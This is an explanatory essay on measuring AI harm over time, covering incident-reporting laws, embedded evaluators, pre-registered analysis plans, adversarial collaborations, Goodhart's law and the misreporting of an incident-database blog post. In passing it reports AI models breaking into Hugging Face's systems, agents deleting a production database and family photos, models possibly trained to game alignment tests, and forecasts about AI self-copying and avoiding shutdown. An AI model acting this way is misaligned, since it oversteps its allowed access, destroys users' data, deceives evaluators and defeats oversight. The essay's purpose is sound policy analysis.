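| EU AI Act | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models; companies behind high-risk systems | High-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | No duty to publish reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones | In force | Anonymised yearly report, first due January 1, 2027 |
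| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | In force from January 1, 2027 | Anonymised yearly report, from January 2028 |

Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports under the EU law go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine them. The 2026 amendments help a little because, according to Orrick, they make the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It is less clear how the delay affects incident reports about high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas says the delay covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and the article on incident reports is in another chapter. But that article can have little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

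California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to the copy of the law on CounselStack, a legal website. New York gives them 72 hours (New York State Senate, *§ 1422. Reporting*, 2026). Both states exempt these reports from public records requests, and both states' yearly reports must leave out trade secrets.

The reporting thresholds are high enough to exclude major events. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same incident was reportable in the EU, but that future ones may not be. Counts of reported incidents in the EU and California could therefore move in different directions even if every company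 obeyed both laws.

Neither state wrote its law with trends in mind. Each law requires incident reports to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally, but not how many people used the model or how the company searched for incidents. The yearly reports will also cover incidents that officials *reviewed* since the last report, which may have happened earlier. Both offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public, so extra staff could raise the count.

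The numbers will probably be small as well. If a state reported four incidents one year and eight the next, the count would have doubled, but two years with the same underlying risk would produce a split at least that uneven 39% of the time. Outsiders can't use capture–recapture on anonymised totals, because they can't tell which cases are also on another list.

New York's registration requirement may prove more useful than it looks, because it will let officials see which companies sent no reports. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that large developers must register by January 1, 2027. Officials could then ask each company that sent no reports to confirm that it had nothing to report. The state's AI oversight office has few people to do this so far, having made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI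 oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

California may soon change what companies report. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends wider incident reporting, though this is not yet law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Both are probably right, since officials learn too little under a law that misses the Hugging Face break-in. But a lower threshold would raise the count as soon as it took effect. Officials could continue the old series alongside the new one by marking which incidents would have qualified under the old rule.

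### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can see things that are never recorded on a government form. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

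With enough access, an evaluator could choose the random sample, test the classifier and publish the counts. The company would then no longer decide what to sample or what to call harmful. Anthropic compares the METR staff to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal powers and a bank can't end their visits. A company that volunteered to be monitored could narrow the scope just when the trend worsened. The Californian recommendations would make independent oversight compulsory, which would help prevent that.

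Privacy is a stronger objection than cost. People tell chatbots about suicidal thoughts, illnesses and crimes, and many would be horrified to learn that a stranger had read what they wrote. Checking only flagged conversations cuts the number of people affected from 235,000 to about 600, but those 600 conversations are probably among the most sensitive. Removing names doesn't reliably hide who someone is when the conversation describes their life. Evaluators could work on the company's computers and take away only totals, which would limit leaks while letting them check the company's work.

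Deciding how long to keep the sample is difficult because a trend study needs old conversations, but any stored conversation could be stolen or demanded by a court. The only way to measure a series break is to run the new classifier on old conversations. A reasonable compromise is to keep a small random sample under strict access rules and delete it after the overlap period, although nobody could then recheck the earliest years with a better method.

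Household surveys and panels of schools or hospitals avoid some of these problems, because participants can give or refuse consent. They also cover harms from every company's products, including open models that no company monitors. They are slower and less detailed than company records, but a company that dislikes the results cannot stop the data collection.

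## Rules agreed before the results are known

Even a well-run household survey or panel of hospitals leaves analysts free to choose the answer they like. For example, with three definitions of harm, three measures of use, two ways of dating an event and two baselines, they could calculate 36 different trends. If some rise and others fall, a campaigner and a company can each publish one that suits them. Analysts can prevent this by putting their choices in writing before they see the results.

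### A written plan

The plan should specify the metric, population, period and analysis precisely enough that someone else with the same data would get the same number. The opening questions of the ROBITT checklist make a good template. Boyd and colleagues want researchers to publish their completed checklist with the study.

The plan should also state which results would count as worse, better or unclear. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* reports that the number of self-driving incidents was roughly flat between December 2020 and November 2024, while incidents per million miles fell. It concludes that more driving, not rising danger, explains the number of incidents. But the fall had a p-value of 0.274, so chance would produce a trend at least that strong about 27% of the time if the rate were constant. A plan with the usual 5% threshold would have classed this result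 as unclear.

The same paper's rules for deepfakes gave the label "endemic mitigated", meaning that controls are containing the harm. Abraham and colleagues instead used "endemic unmitigated" in their main text, because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. They may be right, but readers can't tell whether they would also have overruled the rules if the result had been the more pessimistic label.

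An analysis plan is weaker when the data are already public. Anyone who writes one for the AI Incident Database today knows roughly the counts for 2023 to 2025, so the first fair test is next year's count. Analysts can also develop their method on a random third of the records and run the final version on the rest, although both parts will share the database's biases. If they need to change the plan later, they should publish the date and reason for the change.

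### Frozen data and a log of revisions

Two people following the same plan can get different results if they downloaded the data in different months, because editors keep adding cases to past years. Each release should therefore have a version number and remain available unchanged. The AI Incident Database offers snapshots for download. If the data are too private to publish, the owner can publish a checksum, which is a short code calculated from the file. Recalculating the checksum will give a different code if anyone has altered the data.

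A public log should explain every revision. Suppose a database first reports 200 incidents for year 1 and later raises this to 240. The log shows 25 late reports, 20 cases from a new search of foreign newspapers, and five duplicates removed. The first count for year 2 is 250, including 30 from the new search. Comparing 250 with 240 gives a rise of 4%, and comparing it with 200 gives 25%. The fairest comparison uses the first release for both years and leaves out the new search. It gives 220 against 200, a rise of 10%, and can only be made with the log.

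Analysts should also publish every reasonable analysis together, as Trout and colleagues did with their 45 versions of the insurance index. The plan has to list these analyses and name the primary one in advance. Otherwise a company could add ten versions that all divide by total messages, and most of the results would show a fall. Finding out which choice changes the direction of the trend is more useful than counting how many analyses agree, because the two sides can then see what they disagree about.

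### Opponents who agreed on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand which results would count against their views. One of the largest tested two theories of consciousness. Supporters of global neuronal workspace theory think that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, is central to this process. Supporters of integrated information theory think consciousness depends on how a network's parts influence one another, and expect to find it mainly at the back of the brain.

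Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*. Teams that were committed to neither theory recorded the brain activity of 256 people while they looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters. For two of the three recording methods, the teams used a third of the data to settle the analysis and the rest to test the predictions.

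Both theories got an important prediction wrong. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. Integrated information theory predicted that certain areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as the picture was visible, but they did not.

The test did not settle the dispute. Ferrante and colleagues declined to give a verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves. Supporters of integrated information theory said the results supported their overall claim, and suggested that too few electrodes might explain the failed prediction. One key analysis had only 12 electrodes in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the analysts had chosen recording sites by a looser rule than the registered one. Supporters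 of workspace theory also published their interpretation, according to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*.

Relations between the wider camps were also poor. After the first results in 2023, many experts signed an open letter calling integrated information theory unscientific (Monash Lens, *How does consciousness work?*). *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice.

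The collaboration was still worthwhile, because each side had committed itself to a prediction that failed. However, one side had a reasonable excuse for its negative result, because there were only 12 electrodes. People who disagree about AI harm could copy the method, but they should also agree on how much data would make a negative result convincing.

People who agree on an indicator may remain almost as far apart on how dangerous AI is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not credit the project's arguments for their change of mind.

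The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated that one of the top questions could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap. An indicator of present harm can therefore settle whether that harm grew last year, but most of the disagreement about 2100 would remain.

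### A sample specification

The plan below is for an invented indicator of how chatbots respond to people in crisis. Its definition of harm comes from Mengesha and colleagues.

| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Question | Among conversations in which US users seek support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, what share contain a harmful reply each year? |
| Harmful reply | The chatbot encourages those thoughts or acts, or fails to discourage them. Ending the conversation without offering help counts as failing. |
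| Population | Users aged 13 or over of every chatbot with more than 10 million weekly US users |
| Primary measure | Harmful conversations divided by relevant conversations, in a random sample of 4,000 relevant ones spread over the year, with one per user |
| Grading | Outside evaluators draw the sample. Two readers grade each conversation without knowing its date, company or model. They also regrade 400 from the previous year. |
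| Check A | Testers run the same confidential set of 500 conversations on each chatbot every month. |
| Check B | The same 40 hospitals report how many self-harm patients say a chatbot encouraged them, per 1,000 self-harm patients, including zeros. |
| Worse or better | The 95% interval for the yearly change in the primary measure lies entirely above zero (worse) or below it (better), and neither check clearly moves the other way. |
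| Unclear | Any other result |
| Series break | A change to the definition, the software that finds relevant conversations, the grading guide or the list of companies. Evaluators run the old and new versions together for a year and publish both. If they can't, they start a new series and make no comparison across the break. |
| Release | April 1 each year, with a frozen copy, a revision log, all planned analyses, and the estimated numbers of relevant and harmful conversations |

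If about 10% of relevant conversations contain a harmful reply, a sample of 4,000 a year gives at least an 80% chance of detecting a change to 8% or 12%. Suppose readers find 400 harmful conversations in the first year's sample and 340 in the second. The rate has fallen by 1.5 percentage points, with an interval of 0.2 to 2.8, so the verdict is "better" if the checks don't contradict it. If they found 360 in the second year instead, a company could truthfully advertise a 10% drop, but the verdict would be "unclear" because the interval would run from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 0.3.

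The verdict applies only to the rate. Total harm can still grow while the rate falls, so the plan requires the totals in the same release.

### When people are rewarded for moving the number

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, because people can change the number without changing what it is meant to measure.

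Police forces in England and Wales were under pressure to show that crime was falling, and an officer could help by recording a crime as less serious or not recording it. After a serving officer described such practices to a parliamentary committee, the UK Statistics Authority withdrew the National Statistics status of police-recorded crime figures in January 2014. Later that year the police inspectorate estimated that forces had failed to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, including a third of violent crimes. Targets were part of the reason, but many officers also misunderstood the recording rules.

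Inspectors then audited the police forces repeatedly, and by 2021 the estimated share of reported crimes that the forces recorded had risen from about 81% to 92%. That improvement alone would raise recorded crime by about 14%, creating a false upward trend even if the public reported as many crimes as before.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales was already a better safeguard. It uses household interviews to measure crime, whether or not victims told the police, so officers could not influence it. Police-recorded violence more than doubled in the six years after 2014, but the survey showed no such rise. The increase in the police figures was mostly due to changes in recording, including the addition of new offences to the category.

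AI developers can also move a measure by training a model on it. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. In the sample plan, a company might train its chatbot on conversations like those in Check A. Keeping the test conversations confidential helps, but the company's servers receive every one, so testers would have to replace some each year. The hospital reports are harder to game. Regulators could also weaken the motive to hide cases by punishing false reporting instead of a high rate.

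### Who should own an indicator

A company has the conversations and could publish quickly, but it has the most to lose from a bad figure. Cotra points out that companies do not normally make structured, standardised claims about risk that others can verify or refute. If a company controls both the definition and the data, it can change them when the trend makes it look bad.

A regulator can force every company to take part, but it too has a stake in the figure, because the public judges it partly by whether harm falls. Its enforcement also changes what companies report.

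Statistics offices have experience with surveys, publish on fixed dates and have some legal protection from politicians. That protection didn't stop President Trump from dismissing the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics in August 2025, hours after the bureau sharply revised its earlier job figures. Independent publication also can't fix problems in data that somebody else controls. The Office for National Statistics took over crime statistics from the Home Office in 2012, but the police still decided what went into their records.

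Independent research groups know more about AI and can work faster, but they depend on companies for access. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

It is probably best to divide the work. A regulator would require companies to provide data, independent evaluators would draw and grade the sample, and a statistics office would control the definition and publish the results. Companies could correct factual errors and protect personal data, but not delay publication. No single organisation could then change the reported trend unnoticed, though this would be slower and more expensive than having one organisation do everything.

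### How a blog post became a "study"

The "study" in the *Guardian*'s headline about industrial-scale deepfake fraud was a routine blog post from February 2026. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, described 108 entries that the AI Incident Database had added over three months and wrote that impersonation scams were the largest and most repetitive group. The post gave no rate or denominator and no comparison with an earlier period.

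Nawrocki (2026) made a different mistake four days after the post, in the trade publication PaymentsJournal. *Staying on Guard Against the Growing Use of Deepfakes* said that the database had documented "more than a hundred separate deepfake incidents" in the period, but the 108 entries cover every kind of AI harm, including a robotaxi that reportedly ran over a cat. Judging by their titles, about 26 describe scams that used a faked face or voice, and only about 60 involve synthetic images, video or audio of any kind. Some of the events were also years old, and one dated from 2020.

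The next update shows why these numbers are weak evidence of a trend. In the May 2026 *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton put 22 of 109 new entries in the category of synthetic-media scams and consumer fraud, down slightly from 26. But Atherton had been searching news sources in southeastern Europe for missed cases, and nine of the 22 came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria. Seven of those nine dated from 2023 or 2024. The August *AI Incident Roundup* covers 148 new entries, 36% more than in May, but this is also a count of what editors added, not of what happened in those months.

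Deepfake fraud may well be an industry. The same script turned up in many countries with different local celebrities, which is some evidence of organised production. The post reasonably described the database's new records, and the problem began when other people treated it as a measurement. Abraham and colleagues think the episode shows how much the public wants such declarations, and that there is a responsibility to get them right.

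Publishers could reduce the risk by opening each claim with one of a few fixed labels for its status, such as "description of records", "exploratory analysis" or "result of a registered plan". Atherton's post would have carried the label "description of records", with a sentence explaining that it did not estimate how common deepfake fraud is. Editors could still leave the label out of a headline, but readers who checked the original would see it at once.

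### New harms and urgent decisions

A fixed measure can miss harms that nobody foresaw when writing the plan. In the May update, Atherton noted a cluster of failures by AI agents. One agent reportedly deleted a company's production database, and another a folder containing 15 years of family photographs. The measures in a plan written in 2023 to track chatbots and deepfakes could have improved steadily while such failures spread.

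Agreement also takes time. More than two years passed between the publication of the consciousness protocol and the final paper, and AI companies release several generations of models in that time. Abraham and colleagues argue that governance decisions "cannot wait for perfect data". Companies that profit from delay could prolong the talks by disputing every definition.

Both objections are sound, and they are reasons to keep the fixed part small. A core of perhaps five indicators could keep the same definitions for five years. Analysts would also maintain an exploratory set, which they could change whenever a new harm appeared, and would label every result from it as exploratory. If they followed 20 such indicators and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm on each every year, they should expect about one apparent change a year even if nothing had happened. They should therefore test any striking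 result on the next year's data before moving that indicator into the core.

Urgent decisions do not have to wait for either set. A company can withdraw a feature after a few deaths without proving that deaths are increasing, just as a carmaker can recall a faulty brake. Governments could agree in advance on temporary measures that an exploratory warning would trigger and that would expire on a set date unless better evidence arrives.

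Under this arrangement, an indicator newly added to the core has little history, so its trend will be least reliable when a harm is new and interest is greatest. A harm that spreads within weeks may do most of its damage before anyone can repeat a measurement. Somebody also has to choose the five core indicators, and people who fear job losses, fraud or human extinction will want different ones. Publishing the choice in a written plan won't make all of them accept it.
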